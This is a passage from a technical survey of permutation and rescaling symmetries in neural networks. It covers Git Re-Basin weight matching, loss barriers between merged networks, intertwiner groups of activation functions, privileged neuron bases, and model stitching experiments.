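Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the two networks' weights. Reordering does not change the overall size of B's weights, so this is equivalent to maximizing the sum of products between corresponding weights. For a network with two hidden layers, and thus three weight matrices, the sum is

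⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results.

With a single hidden layer, there is only one permutation to find, and the problem is again a linear assignment. With two, the middle term contains both P₁ and P₂, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

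Git Re-Basin proves that weight matching is NP-hard by showing that an algorithm for it could also solve the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be NP-hard. In that problem, the goal is to find a single order for both the rows and columns of a matrix C that minimizes the sum of the products of its entries with the corresponding entries of another matrix D. Weight matching allows the rows and columns to have different orders. To force the two orders to match, Ainsworth and colleagues add a large number K to each diagonal entry of C and subtract K from each diagonal entry of D. The sum then contains −K² times the number of positions where the two orders agree. If K is large enough, the rows and columns have the same order at the minimum, so that order solves the quadratic assignment problem.

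Their practical algorithm changes one layer at a time. With the other layers fixed, finding the best order for layer l is a linear assignment problem with the table

WₗᴬPₗ₋₁(Wₗᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀPₗ₊₁Wₗ₊₁ᴮ.

The first term compares the neurons' incoming weights, and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm goes through the layers in random sequence, picks the best neuron order for each, and repeats until nothing changes. It always stops, because every change raises the total and the number of orders is finite, but it may stop at an order that is not the best overall.

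Weight matching took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. After weight matching with repeated passes over the layers, the average of two ResNet-50 networks correctly classified 51% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With only one pass, it classified about 7% correctly.

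### Learning the order from the loss

Similar weights or activations do not guarantee a low loss at the midpoint. The straight-through estimator therefore searches directly for the order that minimizes this loss. Training normally works by making many small changes, but neurons can't change places by a small amount. The method gets around this with an auxiliary set of weights that can vary continuously and starts as a copy of A's weights. It then repeats three steps:

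1. Use weight matching to find the order of B's neurons that comes closest to the auxiliary weights.
2. Average the reordered B with A, and compute the loss of the result on training data.
3. Calculate how the loss would change if the auxiliary weights took the place of the reordered B, and adjust the auxiliary weights to lower it.

Of the three methods, this one produced the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin and at a much higher computational cost.

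### Where the barrier disappears

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of networks trained with different random seeds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all three removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. After weight matching or the straight-through estimator, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original.

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20 still had a barrier after weight matching at their standard width. The barrier shrank as the layers became wider, and it disappeared between ResNet-20 networks with 32 times the standard width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that it would be lower still with wider networks.

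The barrier remained early in training and disappeared only gradually. Git Re-Basin also failed for VGG networks trained on MNIST, networks trained on MNIST with an unsuitable learning rate, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries. Later methods for transformers allow changes besides reordering.

In one experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on different data. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into two parts. One part contained 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second part contained the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each part and merged the two networks by weight matching. On the combined data, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy. It did worse than both a network trained on all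 the data and an ensemble, which runs both original networks and combines their outputs.

Averaging itself can cause some of the barrier that remains after matching. Suppose a neuron in the averaged network responds roughly like the average of two matched neurons, whose activations have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is v(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.4, the variance is 30% lower than in the original networks, and this shrinkage can build up from layer to layer. Keller Jordan and colleagues named this variance collapse. Their 2022 method REPAIR corrects it by rescaling the averaged network's neurons so that their activations vary as much as in the originals.

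Networks with batch normalization need a similar correction. Batch normalization standardizes a layer's activations using stored means and variances, which no longer match the activations once the weights are averaged. Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated these values for their ImageNet experiment at the suggestion of Jordan and colleagues. Without such a correction, the barrier can make two networks look more different than they are. But the corrected network does not lie exactly on the straight line between the originals, so its low loss does not strictly establish linear mode connectivity.

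### A pair that no reordering can connect

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks for which no order removes the barrier. The networks classify points (x₁, x₂) in a square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A point belongs to the positive class if x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two neurons, and inside the square both compute

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂).

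The output f is zero in the positive class's region and negative everywhere else, so labeling a point positive when f ≥ 0 solves the task. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B checks them in the opposite order.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, so there are four ways to line up the networks. For two of these, the midpoint network outputs −1 everywhere, so it labels no point positive. For the other two, it outputs −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and labels every point with x₂ ≥ x₁ positive. In all four cases, the midpoint network mislabels a quarter of the square.

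These networks perform the same two checks and agree on every input in the task. The barrier exists because they perform the checks in different layers, and reordering can only move neurons within a layer. So a barrier that remains after the best possible matching doesn't prove that two networks have learned different features.

Entezari and colleagues' conjecture covers only solutions that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues built the networks in their example by hand, so the example does not refute the conjecture. They conclude that linear mode connectivity depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

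A failed search does not refute the conjecture either. The methods examine only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so another order may give a lower barrier than the one they find. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They suggest that the methods fail with narrow networks either because they miss a suitable order or because the networks differ by some symmetry other than reordering. In 2022, Frederik Benzing and colleagues found evidence that a suitable order can exist where a search fails. They took an order found at the end of training, applied it to the networks' untrained starting weights, and found that it could connect those too.

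Mathematicians can prove more about linear networks, which have no activation functions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers linear networks with invertible weight matrices. Their zero-loss solutions can form separate regions, but after a suitable reordering of neurons, a path of zero-loss solutions connects any two solutions. The path may be curved, so this property is weaker than linear mode connectivity.

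### What a low barrier reveals about features

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching does not make the two networks nearly identical, so near-identity does not explain the low barrier. They measured the distance between the networks' weights before and after matching, and the barrier at the midpoint. A negative barrier means that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

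| Network and data | Distance reduction, weight matching | Barrier | Distance reduction, straight-through estimator | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.035 | none | 0.060 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.167 | none | 0.119 |
| Feedforward, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.183 | 2.9% | −0.342 |
| Feedforward, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.033 | 8.9% | −0.037 |

Git Re-Basin uses singular value decomposition to explain how such a small reduction can remove the barrier. This splits a weight matrix into parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and adds the result to the output along another direction. Ten networks trained with different random seeds had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, but the directions differed. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions with large singular values.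 The activations entering a hidden layer also lie mostly along these directions, so these directions have the greatest effect on the layer's output.

Even this alignment was modest. Ito and colleagues scored it from 0 (unrelated directions) to 1 (all directions coincide). When they counted only the directions with large singular values, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 reached at most about 0.2. A successful match can therefore leave large differences in the weaker directions, and it does not establish that each neuron has a close counterpart.

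The straight-through estimator reached similar barriers with even less alignment. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the alignment scores were 0.036 and 0.013, and the weights came no closer together. The estimator seems to find a neuron order that happens to give a low loss at the midpoint without lining up the main directions. The choice of matching method therefore matters for interpretation, even if the barriers look the same.

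Wide networks can have a low loss barrier without any matching. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, widened VGG-11 by a factor of 16 and ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, trained pairs of each on CIFAR-10, and averaged each pair without reordering the neurons. The loss barriers were 0.066 for VGG-11 and 0.087 for ResNet-20, compared with 0.177 and 0.173 after weight matching. Accuracy fell by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points without matching, and by 7.0 and 5.1 points with it. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging also did not reduce accuracy much.

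These loss figures include a correction for the size of the outputs. Averaging the weights shrinks the outputs, which leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes the network less confident. Git Re-Basin therefore multiplied all the outputs by a constant, chosen using 20% of the test data, and measured the loss on the other 80%.

A small example shows how averaging can work without any correspondence between neurons. Suppose that a hidden layer has four neurons, of which network A uses only the first two and network B only the last two, and that all the unused weights are zero. Averaging halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so without an output bias the averaged network computes

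¼(f_A(x) + f_B(x)).

Multiplying this by 2 gives the average output of the two networks. The merged network behaves like an ensemble, with neurons from A and B side by side in the same layer, and no neuron combines a feature from A with one from B.

Ito and colleagues found approximately this structure in their wide networks. Most neurons were barely active, and the active neurons of the two networks overlapped less as width increased. Each network's next layer responded weakly when given the other network's activations. The effect depended on strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages networks to use fewer independent directions. With weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.003, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers.

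Checking the hidden layers of the merged network does not necessarily show whether the two original networks' features correspond. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* explains low barriers by a property in which each layer of the merged network outputs the average of the corresponding layers in the originals. In Ito and colleagues' wide networks, each layer at the midpoint outputs a scaled-down version of this average. The activations point in the same direction in both cases, but the features may correspond in the first, while in the second they are just present side by side. It is more informative to test whether one network's later layers can use the other's activations, as stitching does.

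### Aligning more than two networks

If all trained networks shared one basin, researchers could compare them using a standard order of neurons. This requires more than pairwise connections. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, any two networks can be connected by reordering neurons, but a network may need a different order for each pairing. In the strong version, each network has a single order that connects it to all the others. The paper concludes that existing evidence supports only the weak version, although barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

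In 2024, Ito and colleagues matched networks B and C separately to A, then measured the barrier between B and C. This barrier was lower after weight matching than after the straight-through estimator. Weight matching had aligned both networks' main directions with those of A, and so indirectly with each other.

Ainsworth and colleagues merge several networks with an algorithm called MergeMany, which repeatedly matches each network to the average of the others. They used it to merge five MNIST networks. The merged network had a test loss of 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the original networks, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with about 98.6%.

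Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, criticize MergeMany because the average of networks that have not yet been matched may perform badly and so be a poor target. Their hierarchical method merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. They trained 1,600 feedforward networks on CIFAR-10 and merged them in groups of four and eight. The hierarchical method gave higher accuracy than MergeMany for both group sizes, and its advantage was larger for groups of eight.

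Franke and colleagues also found that merging reduced accuracy much more than the original paper had reported, and they could not reproduce its zero barrier in accuracy. They used an independent reimplementation, so the discrepancy might come from the software. The overall size of the weights fell with every round of merging. This suggests that the matched networks remained quite different, since averaging two nearly identical sets of weights would hardly change their size.

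### Networks whose neurons cannot swap places

Another approach is to design networks in which neurons are not interchangeable, so that separate training runs might give them the same roles without any matching. Derek Lim and colleagues developed such networks in 2024, in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. They fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values and chose a different set for every neuron. The layer's weight matrix becomes

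F + D ⊙ W,

where F contains the fixed weights, W contains the trainable ones, D has a 1 for each trainable position and a 0 for each fixed one, and ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. All training runs share the same F and D. Two neurons can no longer exchange all their weights, because each has fixed weights that training cannot move. Lim and colleagues proved that if every neuron has a different, non-empty set of fixed positions, no permutation symmetry remains.

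Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that removing the exact symmetry is not enough to give neurons stable roles. They call neurons identifiable if independent training runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons. This sense of identifiability concerns which of several possible arrangements training leads to, whereas the one in Sussmann's theorem concerns which weights can produce a given function.

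Their answer depends on the data as well as the architecture. Take a layer with four inputs that carry only two independent signals, a and b:

(a, εa, b, εb), with ε between 0 and 1.

Neuron 1 can use only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third, because their other input weights are fixed at zero. If ε = 0.1, neuron 1 can read a with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to read b, because its only source of b is the weak fourth input. Neuron 2 can read b with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to read a. When neuron 1 reads a and neuron 2 reads b, the sum of squared weights is 1² + 1² = 2. If they swap, it is 10² + 10² = 200. Weight decay favours small weights, so training should tend to assign a to neuron 1 and b to neuron 2 in every run.

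If ε = 1, however, both neurons can read either signal with a weight of 1. They can exchange roles without needing larger weights, even though they are connected to different inputs. The architecture has no exact permutation symmetry, but the neurons are still interchangeable on the available data.

Bürgin and colleagues define a neuron's realization cost for a feature as the smallest overall size its weights can have while computing that feature on the data. The swap cost is the increase in the total squared realization cost when two neurons exchange features. In the example, it is 198 for ε = 0.1 and 0 for ε = 1. If all swap costs are high, only one assignment of features to neurons has a low total squared realization cost, and separate runs should agree on it.

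The fixed weights make swaps expensive when they are large compared with the trained ones and differ enough between neurons. But only differences that affect the layer's response to actual data count. If the data vary in only a few directions, a wide layer will contain neurons whose fixed weights have almost the same effect. Bürgin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the smallest difference between any two neurons, which is proportional to

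σ·√k·m^(−2/k),

where σ is the scale of the fixed weights, k the number of independent directions in the data and m the number of neurons. With 64 neurons, the last factor is 1/64 for k = 2, but about 0.77 for k = 32.

They tested this by training networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights on artificial data, then averaging pairs of them without matching their neurons. The averaged networks' training accuracy was lower than the originals' by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 points for k = 8 and 6.1 points for k = 32. These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting, but the trend agrees with the theory. When the fixed weights were zero, many swaps did not increase the total, and some reduced it.

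The same pattern appeared on real images. Bürgin and colleagues trained eight pairs of each type of network, with feedforward networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10. When the fixed weights were large, averaging without matching worked for the feedforward networks and partly worked for the ResNets. Leaving the neurons in place was then almost as good as the best order activation matching found. When the fixed weights were set to zero, unmatched networks had high barriers, although the architecture still ruled out exact permutation symmetries. Matching lowered these barriers about as well as in ordinary networks, so the neurons had still taken different roles in different runs.

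Data can also make neurons identifiable without large fixed weights. In another experiment, each neuron could use a random 15% of 20 inputs, and its other incoming weights were zero. The data again consisted of two signals, each copied to between one and ten inputs. With one copy, only some neurons could use a given signal, and the networks had a low barrier without matching. With ten copies, about 80% of neurons could use at least one copy of a given signal, and the barrier was high.

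Identifiable neurons would make it easier to compare networks across training runs, but large fixed weights also restrict what the networks can learn. If the trained weights are small in comparison, the ReLU neurons switch on and off for nearly the same inputs in every run. This helps averaging work, but also keeps each network close to the random one it started as. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate certain functions well.

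## Godfrey et al.: which directions in a layer the activation function singles out

Matching neurons one by one, as Git Re-Basin does, assumes that the single neuron is the right unit of comparison. But in a layer with two neurons, the sum and difference of the activations carry the same information as the two activations themselves. Each neuron is one axis of the layer's activation space, and the sum lies along a direction halfway between the two axes. The neuron axes form a privileged basis if something in the architecture or the training makes them different from other directions.

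In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) look for the source of this difference in the activation function. They work out which linear changes to a layer the rest of the network can undo, then test whether trained networks behave accordingly.

### Linear maps that pass through the activation function

Let z = Wx + b be the input to a hidden layer's activation function σ, and suppose we multiply z by an invertible matrix A. The next layer can undo this if A's effect on the activations is also just multiplication by an invertible matrix B:

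σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The matrices A for which such a B exists form the intertwiner group of σ. If σ is the identity function, every invertible matrix belongs to the group, with B = A. A network without activation functions therefore has no privileged basis, because the next layer can undo any rotation.

ReLU allows far fewer changes. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a matrix that swaps two entries and doubles one of them, turning (z₁, z₂) into (z₂, 2z₁). Since ReLU(2z₁) = 2·ReLU(z₁), applying the matrix before or after ReLU gives the same result.

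A rotation by 45 degrees does not have this property. It turns (0, −1) into about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Without the rotation, ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0). Every matrix B maps (0, 0) to itself, so none can turn it into (0.71, 0).

A few such test inputs determine the whole group for ReLU. Let aᵢⱼ be the entry of A in row i and column j, and let eⱼ be the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.

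1. ReLU leaves eⱼ unchanged, so the entries of B must be ReLU(aᵢⱼ).
2. ReLU turns −eⱼ into zero, so ReLU(−aᵢⱼ) must also be zero. A therefore has no negative entries, and B = A.
3. For any positive t, ReLU turns eⱼ − t·eₖ into eⱼ, so ReLU(aᵢⱼ − t·aᵢₖ) must equal aᵢⱼ. This is impossible if aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ are both positive, so no row has more than one positive entry.

Because A is invertible, every row and column has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive. Such a matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. The intertwiner group of ReLU therefore consists of the permutation and scaling symmetries and their combinations.

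Godfrey and colleagues prove a more general result by differentiating both sides of the condition. It covers activation functions that are neither constant nor linear and that are differentiable except at finitely many points. For all of these, A can only reorder neurons and multiply them by numbers. The functions differ in which numbers they allow:

| Activation function | Description | Allowed factors |
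|---|---|---|
| ReLU | replaces negative inputs with 0 | positive numbers |
| Leaky ReLU | shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them | positive numbers |
| Sigmoid | S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | 1 only |
| GELU | smooth relative of ReLU | 1 only |
| Gaussian | bell-shaped curve | 1 and −1 |
| Power | xᵈ | all numbers except 0 |

The intertwiner group contains only symmetries that hold for any weights, so it does not include the hidden symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues describe, which depend on particular weights.

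### Effects on weights and representations

Applying a matrix A from the intertwiner group to the first hidden layer means replacing W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹. This changes the layer's representation from h(x) to Bh(x) but leaves the network's output the same. Zhao and colleagues describe the group as a link between the symmetries of weights and those of representations. In a ReLU network, these symmetries can reorder and rescale a layer's activations but cannot mix the activations of different neurons.

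Batch normalization gives each neuron two free scale factors instead of one. Because it standardizes the neuron's input, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number has no effect on the activations. The gain and bias that follow the standardization can also change scale if the next layer compensates.

Residual connections limit the choice of A. A residual block adds its output g(h) to its input h. If we apply A to the input and a different matrix A′ to the block's output, the sum becomes Ah + A′g(h). For example, let h = (1, 0) and g(h) = (0, 1), so the original sum is (1, 1). If we swap the entries of h but not those of g(h), the sum is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), and no reordering turns this into (1, 1). Godfrey and colleagues show that all layers joined by a chain of residual connections must share the same A. In a transformer, such a chain (the residual stream) runs through the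 whole network.

### The theorem about neuron axes

Godfrey and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the ReLU group to the neuron axes. It concerns rays, where a ray consists of all the non-negative multiples of one direction. The theorem has two parts:

- The group contains exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself.
- If every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays to itself, then each ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction.

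The direction (1, 1), in which two neurons are equally active, shows why the second part holds. Multiplying the first neuron by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1)..., which are all different directions. Any set that contains (1, 1) and that the group maps to itself is therefore infinite. By contrast, the same multiplications leave (1, 0) on the same ray, and swapping the neurons adds only (0, 1).

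Whether two neurons are equally active therefore depends on the coordinates, but if only one neuron is active, that remains true under every reordering and rescaling, as long as we keep track of which neuron it is. The neuron axes are also the only directions a researcher could list from the form of ReLU without looking at weights or data.

Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the theorem might justify the common practice of studying individual neurons. The theorem does not involve data or training, so it does not imply that a neuron responds to one recognizable thing. It also does not make other directions meaningless. If a concept lies along (1, 1) in one network, it lies along (2, 1) in the version where the first neuron is twice as active, and the known rescaling converts one direction to the other. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*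 (2023) also attributes interpretable neurons to activation functions that act on each neuron separately, but it uses methods such as clustering to look for interpretable directions that combine several neurons.

The theorem's second part also depends on the scaling symmetry, which training can break. Godfrey and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out weight decay. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, so the squared weights sum to 17. Changing both weights to 2 gives the same function but lowers the sum to 8, so weight decay favours this version. If training fixes the scale of every neuron in this way, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings. There are finitely many, so every direction belongs to a finite set that the reorderings map to itself. For example, swapping two neurons only exchanges (2, 1) and (1, 2). The same is true of sigmoid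 and GELU layers, which have no scaling symmetry. In these cases, the second part of the theorem no longer singles out the neuron axes, although most rotations are still not symmetries.

The group's definition also requires the condition to hold for every possible z, but real data may produce only some of them. If all the neurons in a layer stay active on all the data, as in the example from Gegenfurtner and colleagues, ReLU acts as the identity function on that data, and many more linear changes satisfy the condition. ReLU therefore privileges the neuron axes only to the extent that neurons switch on and off in practice.

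### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Godfrey and colleagues tested the distinction between group members and rotations on Myrtle CNNs, small convolutional networks with five layers and no residual connections. A convolutional layer produces one channel of activations for each set of weights, so channels correspond to neurons in these experiments.

Godfrey et al. trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching about 87% accuracy. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by either a random matrix that reorders and rescales the activations or a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. They froze the network up to that layer and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. The rotation penalty is the resulting loss of accuracy.

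Over ten trials, the penalty was significantly smaller for reordering and rescaling than for rotation. This agrees with the theory, because the next layer can exactly undo a reordering and rescaling but cannot undo a random rotation for every input. Even 50 epochs of retraining, which can change all the later layers, did not eliminate the difference.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, ran a harsher version of the test on a Myrtle CNN with 92% accuracy. They rotated and froze the first layer, retrained the others, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. The error rose significantly, and more so the deeper they went. Replacing the early layers with random, untrained weights increased the error by a similar amount. Rotating and freezing only one layer also increased the error.

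These results show that a trained network's weights depend on the axes along which ReLU acts, but not that each neuron represents a separate concept. A rotation before ReLU changes which information ReLU discards, as with (0, −1) in the 45-degree example. That change would damage even a network that spread every concept over many neurons.

### Stitching separately trained networks

A network might rely on its neuron axes while another training run arranges its features along different ones. Stitching can test this by joining the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B. For an input x, the stitched network computes

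B_late(φ(A_early(x))),

where φ is the stitching layer. Researchers freeze both networks and train only φ. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the originals, a map of the chosen type can translate A's representation into one that B can use.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to argue that networks that perform well have similar representations. They also found that early layers from a network trained with more data, more parameters or more epochs could improve a weaker network. The same year, Adrián Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the stitching layer to low-rank matrices, which carry information along only a few directions, or to matrices with mostly small entries.

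Godfrey and colleagues restricted the stitching layer to reordering and positive scaling. They proved that if two networks differ only by these symmetries, such a layer can stitch them together with no loss of accuracy. They then trained 100 Myrtle CNNs on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and sampled 32 pairs. The networks had an average accuracy of 91.3%. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus that of the stitched one.

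Godfrey and colleagues searched for the best order by training a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1, then rounding it to the closest permutation matrix. They also updated the stored means and variances for batch normalization, as in the averaging experiments with Git Re-Basin.

The stitched networks came close to the accuracy of the originals when the stitching layer was a full linear map. When it could only reorder and scale channels, they lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer but one. Low-rank maps did worse than reordering and scaling, although they have more adjustable numbers. In a layer with 64 channels, reordering and scaling has 64 factors and a choice of order, a rank-1 map has effectively 127 adjustable numbers, and a full map has 4,096.

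The gap between the full map and the restricted one is evidence that separately trained networks are not reordered and rescaled copies of one another. Some of the gap might arise because the search can miss the best order. But Godfrey and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues (2015) and Wang and colleagues (2018) had already reached the same conclusion. One possible explanation is that the networks spread features over several neurons in different ways. Only the full map can recombine those neurons.

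The success of the full map is limited evidence that A and B share features. The stitching layer is trained on the same labels as the original networks, so it can select and combine whatever helps with classification without matching each feature of A to a feature of B.

ResNet20 networks, which have fewer channels and contain residual blocks, had higher penalties than Myrtle CNNs, particularly inside the blocks. Reordering and scaling did worse there than every other type of stitching layer, and even the full map performed worse than it did outside the blocks. This fits the theory, because a stitching layer inside a block changes the block's own activations but not the copy of the input that bypasses them. Vision transformers also had large penalties with reordering and scaling. Godfrey and colleagues had expected this, because the transformer blocks they stitched do not end in an activation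 function.

García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, use the intertwiner group to improve a type of stitching that needs no trained connecting layer. The original method describes each input by the angles between its representation and those of a fixed set of reference inputs. These angles stay the same under rotation but can change when neurons are scaled by different factors. The new method first standardizes each neuron's activations to remove differences in scale. The resulting description is invariant to reordering and scaling but no longer to every rotation. It gave better results than the original method on a language task that involved joining networks trained on different languages.

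### Privileged but not shared

Brown and colleagues distinguish a privileged basis from a convergent basis, which separate training runs would all reach. They reordered the neurons of independently trained ResNet20 networks for the best match and measured the correlation between paired neurons. This correlation stayed almost constant as they widened the networks by up to 32 times, while the loss barrier between the networks fell. At all but the narrowest widths, paired neurons were more strongly correlated in two untrained networks than in two trained ones. So ReLU can favour the neuron axes in each network without determining which feature lies on which axis, or even whether the same features lie on axes in both networks.

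Neurons in two networks corresponded more closely when the networks shared some early layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied and froze its first blocks, and retrained the remaining layers from a new random start. In ConvNeXt models and vision transformers, freezing two blocks was enough to significantly raise the correlation between the two networks' neurons. The earlier layers seem to partly determine how the later ones are arranged.

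However, Khosla and Williams (2023) found in *Soft Matching Distance* that individual neurons in separate networks respond to the same inputs more similarly than chance would predict, including in deep layers. Their method can divide one neuron's match among several partners. The finding is compatible with the stitching gap, since neurons can match better than chance and still be far from one-to-one copies.

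### Counting interpretable neurons before and after rotation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the neuron axes were no easier to interpret than random directions. They collected the images that produced the largest activations along each direction, and the images for random directions had as much in common as those for single neurons. If the neuron axes matter for interpretation, they should be easier to interpret than random directions.

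David Bau and colleagues introduced a more systematic measure in *Network Dissection* (2017). It uses images in which people have labelled the pixels showing particular objects, textures, colours and other concepts. For each channel, the method marks the image regions with the highest 0.5% of activations and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a channel's regions cover 100 pixels, the concept's regions cover 300 and they share 40, the score is 40/360, or about 0.11. A channel counts as interpretable if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04.

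Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the 256 channels of a layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated representation contains the same information, because one can undo the rotation, but the number of interpretable channels fell as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. These results count against the idea that concepts are equally easy to find in every direction.

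Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the drop depends on the activation function. They rotated the outputs of residual blocks in three networks trained on ImageNet, without retraining the networks. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to these outputs. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt of similar design, which also has no activation function at this point.

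| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Interpretable channels as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| ResNet-50 without the final ReLU | none | about the same number |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The result supports studying individual neurons where an activation function acts on them, but not elsewhere. The two ResNets are the best comparison because ConvNeXt also differs in other ways. However, Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet themselves, to 76.1% accuracy, and used existing weights for the standard one, so the training also differed. Both networks without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable channels to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

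The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If no direction were special, rotation should make no difference, but here the original axes were worse than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues also found an increase for convolutional layers inside the ResNets' residual blocks. They call this increase surprising, and the intertwiner group does not predict it.

### Moving the special directions

A more direct test is to change the directions that the activation function singles out and see whether the representations shift to match. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) did this with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a hidden layer and then reconstruct it. Bird replaced the usual activation function with one that applies tanh along chosen directions, which rarely lined up with the neuron axes.

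To detect clustering, Bird rotated a cone through the activation space and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. In the example Bird presents as typical, a network with 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its centre. After training, the share rose each time the cone passed some of these directions, while before training it was low throughout. The activations did not cluster around the neuron axes when the activation function singled out other directions. The layer Bird measured had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the network's learned weights.

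A second experiment removed the special directions altogether. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that shortens the whole activation vector without turning it:

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖)·z/‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. With two neurons, ordinary tanh shortens a vector of length 5 to a length of about 1 if it lies along a neuron axis, but to about 1.41 if it lies halfway between two positive axes. The modified version gives a length of about 1 in every direction. Rotating z therefore has the same effect before and after the function, so every rotation belongs to its intertwiner group.

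Representations tended to form separate clusters with ordinary tanh and to remain continuous with the modified version. Bird found the same contrast with variants of leaky ReLU. This supports the idea that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small autoencoders. Bird deliberately left out other features that might single out directions, such as normalization layers and the one-output-per-class format of classifiers. Larger networks usually contain several of these features, which may favour different directions.

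*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops additional activation functions that treat all directions alike. In a feedforward network that uses them, rotating a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A claim about one of its neurons would then depend on the choice of coordinates, even if the researcher kept track of every reordering and rescaling.

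## What similarity scores between representations can show

If no direction in a layer is special, comparing neurons one by one makes little sense, but researchers can still compare whole layers. A similarity score is a single number computed from the activations of one layer in each of two networks on the same inputs. Computing the score, unlike stitching, requires no further training. Neuroscientists use the same scores to compare artificial networks with recordings of brain activity.

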